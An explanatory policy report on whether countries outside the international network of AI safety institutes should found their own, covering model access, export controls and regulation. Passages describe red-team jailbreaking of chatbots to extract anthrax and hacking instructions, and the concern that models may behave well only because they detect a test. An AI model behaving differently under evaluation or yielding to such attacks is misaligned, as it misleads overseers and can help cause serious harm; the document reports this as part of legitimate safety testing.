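# Should a country outside the network of AI safety institutes build its own?

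## What AI safety institutes do and which countries are outside their network

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and advises government on their risks, usually without any power to make or enforce rules. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Within a year, Japan, Canada, France, Singapore and the European Union had founded similar bodies or given the task to existing ones. Ten governments and blocs now belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or "the Network"), through which these bodies compare their methods. Most countries are not members. A government outside the Network can found its own institute, hoping that staff who can test AI models will give it more influence over the rules for them. It can instead spend the money on something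 else and assign its scarce experts to other work, which may give it more influence than an institute would.

### Frontier models, evaluations and institutes

The institutes work mainly on frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The term entered diplomacy with the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the first AI Safety Summit in England in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) quotes the declaration's description of them as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This threshold rises as models improve. A model at the frontier in 2023 is now well behind it, so an institute has to keep testing new models to keep its advice current.

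An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Araujo and colleagues report that in early evaluations, staff at the British institute (UK AISI, founded as the AI Safety Institute and now the AI Security Institute) examined whether models could help someone carry out a cyberattack, offer expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that could serve harmful ends, or take a series of actions on their own in ways that people would find hard to control. They also tested whether users could get round a model's safeguards by "jailbreaking" it, which means wording requests so that it gives answers its developer meant to block.

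Much depends on when the testers get to see the model. Pre-release access is permission to test a model before the public can use it. With such access, an institute can report a dangerous capability while the developer still has time to add safeguards or delay the launch. Without it, the institute has to work with what everyone else can reach: the commercial product, or open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone with enough computing power can run them. (The Network's own first joint test used an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.)

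A regulator can demand documents, order a product off the market or fine the company that sells it, whereas an AI safety institute can ask for access and publish what it finds. The Centre for Future Generations writes in *The global AI safety institute network, explained* that the institutes "will only guide regulation, not make it". Araujo and colleagues describe the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They see advantages in this arrangement, because regulatory powers bring procedural duties and political disputes that would slow down a small body of specialists. They also think that being inside government probably helped the institutes negotiate access, because companies that refuse to cooperate voluntarily risk compulsory rules later.

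The European Union's AI Office is the exception, because it represents the bloc among the institutes and also enforces the AI Act, a law that binds companies selling AI in the European market. The Centre for Future Generations doubted in 2024 that one office could do both jobs well, since companies may be less open with a tester that can also penalise them. It noted that the AI Office's safety unit had no head more than 100 days after the office's launch, whereas the British body had published its first progress report after 81 days. That comparison covers a few months of recruitment, so it is weak evidence of how a combined office performs once it is staffed.

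Institutes without regulatory powers also differ widely in how much research they do. The British institute develops its own tests and does research. Japan announced that its institute would do no research and development, and planned to use partner institutes' evaluations. A country considering a "national body" (an institute, office or unit of its own) may therefore have in mind either a research laboratory with dozens of scientists or a small team that runs other people's tests on models used locally.

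### How the Network formed

The Network began with the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government. The leaders of Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States endorsed it at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. They declared a shared ambition to develop an international network "among key partners", but did not define who could be one. The next day, a much wider group of ministers, including those of India, Indonesia, Chile, Nigeria and Kenya, issued a separate statement, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database.

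In September 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce, in *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024), named ten "initial members" of the network: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was included although it had not signed the Statement of Intent in Seoul, while Germany and Italy had signed it but were not named as separate members.

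The members first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the United States as chair. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called, chose four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and "inclusion", meaning sharing information and technical tools with countries in all regions. Scientists from governments outside the network also joined the discussions, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, a fact sheet from NIST, the US standards agency that housed the American institute.

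A year later, after a meeting in San Diego, the Network took its present name and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a re-focus on the science of measurement. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) pointed out that the new name omitted "safety". The United States had already renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The Network still had the same ten members in July 2026, when it met in Seoul and completed its first guidance document, as AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) records.

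Since then, no government appears to have announced that it was joining the Network. In Paris on 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, which acknowledges that the Network may have a role in making evaluation methods accessible to more countries. The Government of the Netherlands' text of the declaration does not mention new members.

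The Network's main public statements also contain no admission rule. The closest they come is describing who takes part. The U.S. Department of Commerce expected experts from each member's institute "or equivalent government-backed scientific office", and the mission statement refers to institutes and "government mandated offices". The launch fact sheet left governance and structure for the members to discuss. Araujo and colleagues had warned in October 2024 that the Network might struggle to settle membership criteria and that countries left out might feel unfairly treated. A finance ministry asked to pay for an institute therefore has no published list of requirements to plan against.

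### A seat and an institute are separate things

Several members joined the network before they had an institute. Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with an institute or something like it in the autumn of 2024. That count was generous because it included Canada, which had published almost nothing about its plans. The table compares their count with the Seoul signatories and the network's members.

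| Jurisdiction | Signed the Seoul Statement of Intent, May 2024 | Had an institute or similar body, autumn 2024 | Own seat at the launch, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, EU, France, Japan, Singapore, UK, US | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Australia, South Korea | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kenya | No | No | Yes |
| Germany, Italy | Yes | No | No |

At the launch, South Korea was already preparing its institute and pledged research money through it. Australia contributed through its national science agency, CSIRO, and announced an institute only in late 2025. Kenya, the only African member, sent a diplomat, Special Envoy for Technology Philip Thigo, according to the Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. It is doubtful whether Kenya has an institute even now. Capital FM's *Kenya moves to regulate AI, but who will call the shots?*,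 an August 2026 survey of the country's AI strategy, bills and draft policies, names several competing authorities but no safety institute.

These cases date from the network's founding, when the organisers were choosing the first members and could include a country for its region or diplomatic weight. They show that a country did not need an institute to join in 2024, but a country that applies now may face a different standard.

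### The countries outside

The countries without a seat of their own fall into three groups, and an institute would change something different for each.

The largest group of countries has neither a seat in the network nor an institute. Many of them still take part in AI diplomacy, and some have joined other organisations. Ethiopia, for instance, is one of 29 founding members of the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Some countries are hard to classify. Eswatini has launched an AI safety standards centre, which should reduce dependence on assessments from abroad, according to Omelo's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*. Whether such a centre counts as an AI safety institute depends on how much the state supports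 it and whether its staff test advanced models.

India and China have bodies that work on AI safety but no seats in the network, so the lack of an institute cannot be what keeps them out. China's absence drew notice from the start because its government had attended the Bletchley summit, as Silicon UK pointed out in *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November*.

The remaining group is the 26 EU member states other than France. The European Commission represents them in the network, while France has its own seat beside the EU's. The AI Act also applies to these states and they help enforce it, so a Dutch or Finnish institute would add technical staff to a system that already has legal force. Germany decided in June 2026 to create an institute (DE-AISI), although the Commission already represents the country.

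### What counts as regulatory influence

Regulatory influence means the ability to change domestic rules, the conduct of AI developers, or international rules and standards. A country can gain influence over one of these without gaining any over another.

Domestic rules are the laws, procurement conditions and official guidance that a government adopts. Kenya's proposed Artificial Intelligence Bill, for example, would create a commissioner to oversee AI. Even a very small state can change its domestic rules.

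Developers' conduct covers what companies test, disclose, fix or hold back, whether or not the law requires it. In Paris, the signatory companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, committed to disclosing known risks and supporting evaluation by qualified independent evaluators. The commitment applies "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so it does not entitle a new institute to test anything.

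Outside countries have already had some success with international rules and standards, which range from treaties to the technical methods testers use to measure a model. In September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland, neither of which has its own seat in the network, started a call for mandatory testing before release and sufficient access for qualified evaluators. The Independent Singapore's *Singapore to sign joint statement on AI safety with 21 other nations* describes these demands, and The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that neither the United States nor China took part. The Paris Declaration later cited the call as part of its groundwork. Norway and Finland therefore helped set an agenda, but they have not yet changed a rule that binds the companies building frontier models, most of which are American or Chinese.

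The political scientists David Bach and Abraham Newman argue in *The European Regulatory State and Global Public Policy* (2007) that market size alone does not give a state influence over international rules. A large market gives a government leverage because foreign companies want to sell there, but the government also needs regulatory capacity to use that leverage. They divide this capacity into three parts. Expertise lets officials identify a problem, write a workable rule and check whether companies follow it. Coherence means that authority is clear enough for companies and foreign governments to know whose decision counts. The power to sanction lets the state punish a company that breaks the rule, or shut it out of the market.

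By this measure, an institute mainly supplies expertise. It can add coherence if ministries and regulators agree to rely on its findings, but in a country such as Kenya, where Capital FM found several authorities drafting overlapping AI rules, another body could just as easily add to the confusion. It brings no power to sanction unless the legislature grants that power to the institute or to a regulator that acts on its results. It also does not enlarge the country's market. In a country with many customers and an enforceable AI law, an institute would add expertise to the market and legal powers already in place. In a small country without such a law, its influence would depend on the quality of its work and on who chose to listen.

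## Getting foreign developers to open their models to a national body

An AI safety institute can offer expertise on frontier models only if its staff can test them. Most of these models belong to a few American companies, which usually decide for themselves who gets access to a model before its release. UK AISI appears to have obtained more access from these companies than any other government body outside the United States. In 2026 it learned how much that access depended on the US government.

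### From the agreement to the findings

UK AISI tests models under voluntary agreements with the large developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The Indian Express reported in a May 2026 profile that the idea for the institute came out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Few countries outside the network could start by bringing together the heads of three leading developers.

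A developer gains from an agreement if the testers know something its own staff do not. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* says the institute was founded partly because tests that bear on national security require very sensitive knowledge, which only governments hold. A company can hire virologists and professional hackers, but it cannot normally read intelligence about the attacks a hostile group is planning. A national body without comparable knowledge would have to offer something else, such as tests in languages that few of the developer's employees speak.

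The two sides then have to settle who may query the model, on which computers, and what the testers may publish. Leaks are a bigger worry than with a commercial product, because testers sometimes receive a version without the usual safeguards. UK AISI had such a version when it tested the hacking skills of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before the public release in November 2026, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Anyone who stole access to that version could have asked it for help with cyberattacks that OpenAI tries to block in the public one, so developers have reason to insist on secure premises and vetted staff. UK AISI also shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

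In some tests, staff try to defeat a model's safeguards. In spring 2026 four UK AISI experts tried to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions until it gave them instructions. The institute's testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Other tests measure what a model can do when it cooperates. One is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours.

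Even UK AISI's researchers receive no information about how companies train and build their top models. They can report that a model gave dangerous instructions, but they have less evidence about why. They also find it harder to rule out that a model behaved well only because it had detected the test, a possibility the institute is studying.

After a test, UK AISI sends its results to the developer, whose engineers try to fix the faults and report back. Safeguards seem to have improved during this cooperation. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, compares how long the institute's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", one that works generally and not just for one request. The time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly 40-fold. Developers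 were also working on safeguards themselves, so the figure does not isolate the institute's contribution.

An institute that tests models can also give its own government an early briefing, even when the developer changes nothing. On 29 November 2026, UK AISI wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will suffice for much more capable systems. He cited the letter before a parliamentary committee the next day (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

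### What UK AISI could test in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because it feared that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. Instead, it gave access to selected organisations through a cybersecurity programme called Project Glasswing (Biswas, *Anthropic 'abruptly' disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*). UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

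Two months later the US government cut off foreign access to the next models in the series. Anthropic had just launched Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, for a smaller group of customers. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce directed Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for all customers instead of trying to sort customers by nationality. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first time the US is known to have used export controls on a particular frontier model.

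The US government was worried about a possible way round Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards when it issued its order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls less than three weeks later without ever having explained them. As Anthropic described it at the time, the order made no exception for government testers in allied countries.

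On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI, even though the institute had worked on Mythos Preview in April. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* notes that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release tests, and that comparable US testers did have access. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a House of Commons committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model. But OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its public release the same week, as a government spokesperson pointed out in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*.

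On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. According to CNA, the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. If a model can find unknown flaws in common software, it is useful to attackers until someone patches those flaws, and the government that tests it first can repair its own systems first.

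*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official defended the request on the grounds that "they're American companies" and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, whose story appeared in Business Standard. Ministers never publicly confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

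It is unclear who decided to withhold Mythos 5.1. Anthropic launched it more than three weeks before anyone reported the request, so the company may have made the choice alone. But Anthropic said at the launch that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners, and the official's remark about a standing policy suggests that the government had a say from the start. If that policy already existed, the test of GPT-6 Astra fits it only if US agencies had finished their own review of Astra in time.

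The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US government had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that access returned after 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap may have been longer for Mythos 5.1, which the institute did not have on 1 September. Narayan did not say in his announcement whether the institute had since received that model.

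By the start of December, UK AISI was again publishing results from a pre-release test, this time of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so cooperation with the company had resumed in practice as well as in ministers' statements. The model had solved the institute's most advanced cyber test in 5 hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 of computation. Staff had expected that test to remain useful for several months.

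### Does a competent body earn access?

The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* reported that the IT industry association Bitkom urged the government to hire specialists with an international reputation for its planned DE-AISI, so that the institute could test models on an equal footing with Anthropic or OpenAI. This advice assumes that developers will give a government body access to their models if it is competent, an argument that would appeal to many outside countries. The British record supports some of its premises better than others.

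A national body needs developers to want outside testers, and there is fairly good evidence that they do. Companies have kept giving models to UK AISI although no law requires it, and they use the faults it finds to strengthen their products. But a second or third foreign tester may be less useful to them if it would only find the same faults. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that UK AISI already faces growing competition from other public bodies and from American non-profit organisations.

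A new body must also show its skill before anyone gives it privileged access. UK AISI has made this easier by publishing its testing software, Inspect, which several other national institutes already use. In June 2026 it released more of the software behind its evaluations. A new team can therefore practise on open-weight models with much the same tools as UK AISI. But every other new team can do the same, so a developer still needs a reason to prefer one of them.

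Another assumption is that developers choose their testers for competence. UK AISI received Mythos Preview in April, but the institutes in Japan, Canada and India did not receive it for safety testing, even though Japan and Canada belonged to the Network. This is consistent with the assumption, because those institutes may have been less able to test such a model, especially Japan's, which was not meant to do research. But UK AISI also had about 100 employees, a far larger budget, staff from the British intelligence agencies and a relationship with the companies that went back to 2023. Because it was the only foreign government body given access, nobody can tell which of these differences mattered to Anthropic.

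The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, might be a counterexample. Bloomberg reported that it was due to receive access to Mythos, although ENISA could not confirm this when The Decoder asked. ENISA is not an AI safety institute. If it did get the model, the likelier reasons are its role in protecting European networks and the size of the EU market. The purpose may have been to find weaknesses in European systems rather than to judge whether the model is safe. Germany is not yet a test of the argument, because DE-AISI had no results to show when the government decided to create it.

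The argument fails most clearly in assuming that developers are free to share their models. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to shut out all foreigners, and in September it asked two companies to make British testers wait. The attitude of the developers' home government had changed since April, while nothing suggests that UK AISI had become less competent. An outside country with weaker ties to Washington than Britain should expect treatment at least as restrictive.

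Access also came back through politics. Narayan had lobbied for the reversal, according to the Telegraph's account in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He credited a summit with King Charles III with bringing ministers and technology executives together. The institute's competence may still have helped him, since a minister can hardly argue for access that no one in his government could use. At most, the British case suggests that a skilled institute makes access worth bargaining for. The government also needs influence in the developer's home country to get that access. Asked how durable the arrangement was, Narayan said that a country relying on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

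US law has since become slightly more permissive. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed a general export control category for the weights (the parameters) of the most advanced models, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The government had already said it would not enforce the regulation that created this category, so the change matters little in practice. It also does not rule out another directive like the one in June, which named two particular models.

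### Routes that need no invitation

A country that cannot count on a developer's goodwill can give its officials a legal right to demand access. The European Commission has had enforceable powers of this kind since 2 August 2026. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model when the provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance with the law, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. The Commission can request access through an API (the interface through which other programs query a model) or other technical means, including access to the source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

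The power belongs to the Commission, so the Dutch or Finnish government cannot use it on its own. But the Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, and an institute in a member state could try to supply them. The institute might then get access to a closed model without an agreement with the developer.

The legal route is slower than a voluntary test. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a provider puts a model on the market, so the Commission will normally see a model at or after its European launch. The Commission may never gain access to a model such as Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic at first offered only to organisations in the United States. The power is only a few months old, and no one knows yet how companies will respond when the Commission uses it against their wishes.

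American export controls could also conflict with it. If the Commission demanded access to a model that the US government had forbidden the developer to show to foreign nationals, the company would have to break EU or US law or withdraw the model from Europe. Anthropic's reaction in June, when it switched off two models for everybody, suggests that companies may choose to withdraw. The EU is in a stronger position than most in such a dispute because developers lose a great deal if they leave its market. Even if a small country copied Article 92 word for word, companies might stop selling there or ignore its requests.

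Any government can test a model once it is on sale. Staff can open an account on release day and question the same product that citizens and companies use. This works well for checking safeguards, because criminals will have to defeat the same ones. It also lets a national body look for faults that matter locally, such as a model refusing a dangerous request in English but answering it in Swahili.

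Released versions are less useful for finding out what a model could do at its most dangerous. OpenAI sold GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter protection against high-risk cyber requests than the version UK AISI tested, and required extra security checks before giving customers wider access. A tester using an ordinary account might record a refusal where UK AISI had recorded a successful attack. The developer can also change the product between tests, or suspend the tester's account for behaving like an attacker. Customers can lose access altogether, as they did in June, and some models never go on general sale.

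Open-weight models avoid most of these problems. A national body can run such a model on its own computers, where no company or foreign government can switch it off. Its staff can remove the safeguards to see what the model does without them, and train it further to find out what a determined group could turn it into. They can publish what they find without anyone's consent.

The disadvantage is delay, which Epoch AI, an American research organisation, put at about four months when it estimated in May 2026 how far open-weight models were behind closed ones. How much the delay matters depends on how fast AI is improving. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the length of some cyber tasks that AI systems could complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months in 2025. At that rate, a four-month lag means the best closed model can handle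 tasks about 1.4 times as long as the best open one. If the doubling time fell to four months, the closed model would handle tasks twice as long. Four months is an average, and the lag in a particular skill such as hacking may be longer or shorter.

Running large open-weight models takes many advanced chips. The US rule of November 2026 requires a licence for such chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, among others, with exceptions for certain buyers linked to the United States. A national body in one of these countries could still rent computing power, but it would rely on a provider that may also be subject to foreign law.

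### When each route shows a new capability

Anthropic's Mythos series can be used to date these routes. The table shows when a country using each route would first have seen the level of capability that Mythos Preview reached in April 2026. The open-weight date is a projection from Epoch AI's average.

| Route | First sight of the capability | What the testers can examine | What can block the route |
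|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the developer (UK AISI) | April 2026 | The model itself, for some models without the public version's safeguards | The developer or its home government |
| UK AISI's published findings | April 2026, six days after the announcement | Only the results that UK AISI chose to publish | UK AISI loses access or keeps its results private |
| Publicly released version (Fable 5) | June 2026, with an interruption from 12 June to about 1 July | The commercial product with its safeguards | Suspension of the product, or no public release |
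| Legal power (European Commission) | August 2026 at the earliest, when its powers began | The model, possibly including its source code | A lengthy procedure, or a model that is not on the EU market |
| Open-weight model | About August 2026 | All the parameters, with the safeguards removed if the testers wish | A longer lag than average, or too few chips |

The Commission's powers began in August 2026, so it can act on later models from the day they launch in Europe, and the delay will depend on its own procedure. The open-weight date is four months after the announcement in April. If the four months are counted from the release of Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model on general sale, the date moves to October.

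When a developer restricts a model to its home country, the usual ways for a foreign body to get access may not work. UK AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 when the model launched on 1 September, and testers could not use an ordinary account because no version was on general sale. The EU AI Act may not have applied, because the model was not on the European market. Going by Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models, one of similar ability would appear around the beginning of January 2027. That could be the first chance for most outside countries to test such a capability themselves.

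A country that only wants to know about a new danger can often learn of it from the British within days, without its own institute. Burnham has also offered to open UK AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Germany had already signed a joint statement with Britain on advanced AI safety in June. But a partner of UK AISI depends on Britain's access to models and on what the developers allow Britain to share. It would have lost sight of Mythos 5.1 when UK AISI did.

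The timing also determines what a national body can ask of a developer. Once the model is on sale, the body can no longer ask for the launch to be postponed. The company can still add safeguards or withdraw the model, although some users may already have exploited a fault. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded. Even without the developer's cooperation, testers who find a danger after release can warn hospitals, banks and government departments to protect themselves.

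## How test results change domestic rules and company behaviour

An institute cannot correct a fault it finds in a model, but it can tell the developer, who may fix it. If the country has a regulator with power over AI companies, the institute can also tell the regulator, which may order a fix. It can also tell ministers, who may change how the government protects itself or ask parliament for a new law. Any of them can decline to act. UK AISI has three years of results with developers, but Britain still has no frontier AI law for a regulator to enforce.

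### What developers do with a finding

The Indian Express reported that by May 2026, UK AISI's testers had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had examined, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the institute's parent department, write that the institute has identified "dozens" of vulnerabilities in models before their release.

Suppose testers find a wording that gets a chatbot to explain how to prepare a poison. The company's engineers first have to reproduce the result. They can then retrain the model to refuse, add a filter that catches such answers, or block accounts that make such requests. A hurried repair may stop only the request the testers reported, so if they still have access, they can try again with different wording.

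The developer can withhold its model from the institute, argue that a fault is unimportant, or launch on schedule without fixing it. The institute can threaten to publish its findings, but the details of a working attack would help criminals, and a company embarrassed in public may not share its next model. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. But each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether its models meet it, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

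Outsiders can't easily tell how often developers refuse. The "dozens" are faults the institute found, and companies may have repaired fewer. Safeguards have become harder to defeat, but that may not be because of the institute, since companies have their own reasons to stop customers from extracting weapons instructions. A better test of the institute's influence would be whether companies repair a fault when doing so delays a launch or makes the product less useful.

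A new institute in a small country would depend even more on the developer wanting to fix the problems it finds. For example, it might find that a model gives dangerous answers in a language with few speakers. The company may fix this quickly if the same prompts also get dangerous answers in English, but slowly otherwise.

### What a regulator needs before it can act

A regulator can turn a finding into an order only if the law already forbids what the testers found, so someone must have decided beforehand how much danger is too much. The regulator also needs evidence that will survive an appeal, so the testers have to record which version of the model they tested and be able to repeat the result. Even then, the institute may have promised the developer confidentiality, the regulator may decide the matter is outside its remit, and the company can challenge the order in court.

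Nobody in Britain has the power to act on most findings about frontier models. The committee lists ten gaps in the country's safeguards, including no agreed limits on risk, no legal powers to obtain models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to halt a deployment. Britain leaves AI to the regulators of individual sectors, so a health regulator might act on a fault in a chatbot that hospitals use, but it could not make the developer hold back the underlying model.

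South Korea's AI safety institute operates alongside an AI law. The institute opened in November 2024 within a state research centre for electronics and telecommunications. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, said it would cooperate with companies, not regulate them. Its staff study risks, develop evaluations and work on standards with institutes abroad.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, gives the institute a legal basis but leaves enforcement to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The strictest safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, which only very large training runs reach. The company responsible for such a system must identify and reduce its risks throughout its life, monitor safety incidents and report the results to the ministry. Officials can demand documents, inspect premises and order a company to stop or correct a violation.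 Large foreign providers without an office in South Korea must name a representative there, to whom the ministry can send orders.

Korean findings can therefore reach an official with legal powers. If the institute showed that a company's risk report had missed a dangerous ability, the ministry could investigate and demand a correction. The company can refuse a voluntary test, but it cannot lawfully withhold its risk report from the ministry. But the maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. A large American developer would probably worry more about a public order against it than about the fine.

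### Should the tester and the regulator be separate?

The main argument for separating testing from enforcement is that developers share more with a body that cannot punish them. The Centre for Future Generations raised this argument about the EU's AI Office. A company that gives testers a model without its safeguards also gives them evidence that a regulator could use against it. If the testers could impose fines, the company's lawyers would want to limit what the testers saw.

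Companies have voluntarily given UK AISI models without the public safeguards, which offers some support for the idea that they share more with a tester that cannot punish them. But UK AISI has never had the power to punish anyone, so nobody can say how much less it would have received with that power. The EU's AI Office both tests models and enforces rules, but its enforcement powers are too recent for a useful comparison.

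If a separate institute passes everything it learns to the regulator, a developer also has almost as much reason for caution as if the regulator had run the test. A law that relies on developers being open with testers therefore has to specify what the testers must report. It could, for example, require them to report only serious faults that the developer has not fixed within a set period. Companies would then benefit from revealing problems early, but the regulator might learn too late about a fault that criminals were already exploiting.

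Supporters of separation can still want strong rules. The Commons committee proposes a new regulator, distinct from UK AISI, that could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a deployment, and suspend a service. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, and the institute would supply the technical evidence. The regulator would need some specialists of its own to judge that evidence, or it would have to trust the institute.

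During House of Lords debates on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, Lord Tarassenko proposed amendments on statutory powers for UK AISI, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, and Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience. The government rejected the idea of a single regulator at the time.

### What ministers and parliament do with a finding

A government that is warned about AI hacking can repair its own computers without anyone's permission, even if the developer does nothing. In a speech on 12 October 2026, Narayan, the AI minister, said that he and two colleagues would lead an urgent effort to use frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems before attackers did. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that civil servants had already found and patched more than 400 software flaws at internal events. The Government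 Cyber Coordination Centre organised those events, so the fixes can't be credited to UK AISI.

Imposing duties on developers requires a law, and the British government has been slow to propose one. Its AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. In his October speech, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords. The amendments would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, among other things.

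Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that researches the social effects of AI, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that these plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". A duty to report incidents was only under consideration, and she warned that it might apply only to operators of essential services that suffer an attack, and not to the companies whose AI caused it.

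The government has since partly addressed her complaint about powers. In October it tabled a clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). If parliament passes the clause, it may become illegal for a developer to refuse a British test. Enforcing this against companies based abroad would still be difficult.

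In its report of 18 November, the Commons committee still listed the lack of legal access to models among the ten gaps and called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. A committee can only recommend such a bill. The government controls most of the parliamentary timetable and can refuse by not scheduling the bill.

### Does an institute delay legislation?

Some critics suspect that voluntary institutes are one reason for the wait for legislation. A minister who has founded an institute can point to it when asked what the government is doing about AI, which makes a difficult bill seem less urgent. The institute's leaders also have a reason to keep quiet about the need for regulation, because the companies that supply models for testing would oppose it.

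Britain fits this account, since it still had no frontier AI law three years after founding UK AISI. Narayan's speech also presented the country's scientific institutions, alongside legislation, as part of the answer. Australia followed a similar course for a while. The Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (April 2026) presented the new AI Safety Institute as one of the government's measures while keeping existing laws as "the foundation" for dealing with AI risks.

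But a government that does not want a law can delay it without an institute. Both countries were also trying to attract AI companies, which could explain their caution equally well. South Korea is evidence against the idea that institutes generally replace legislation, because its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, a month after its institute opened. Legislators had worked on the bill for years, so the institute came too late to serve as an excuse for delay.

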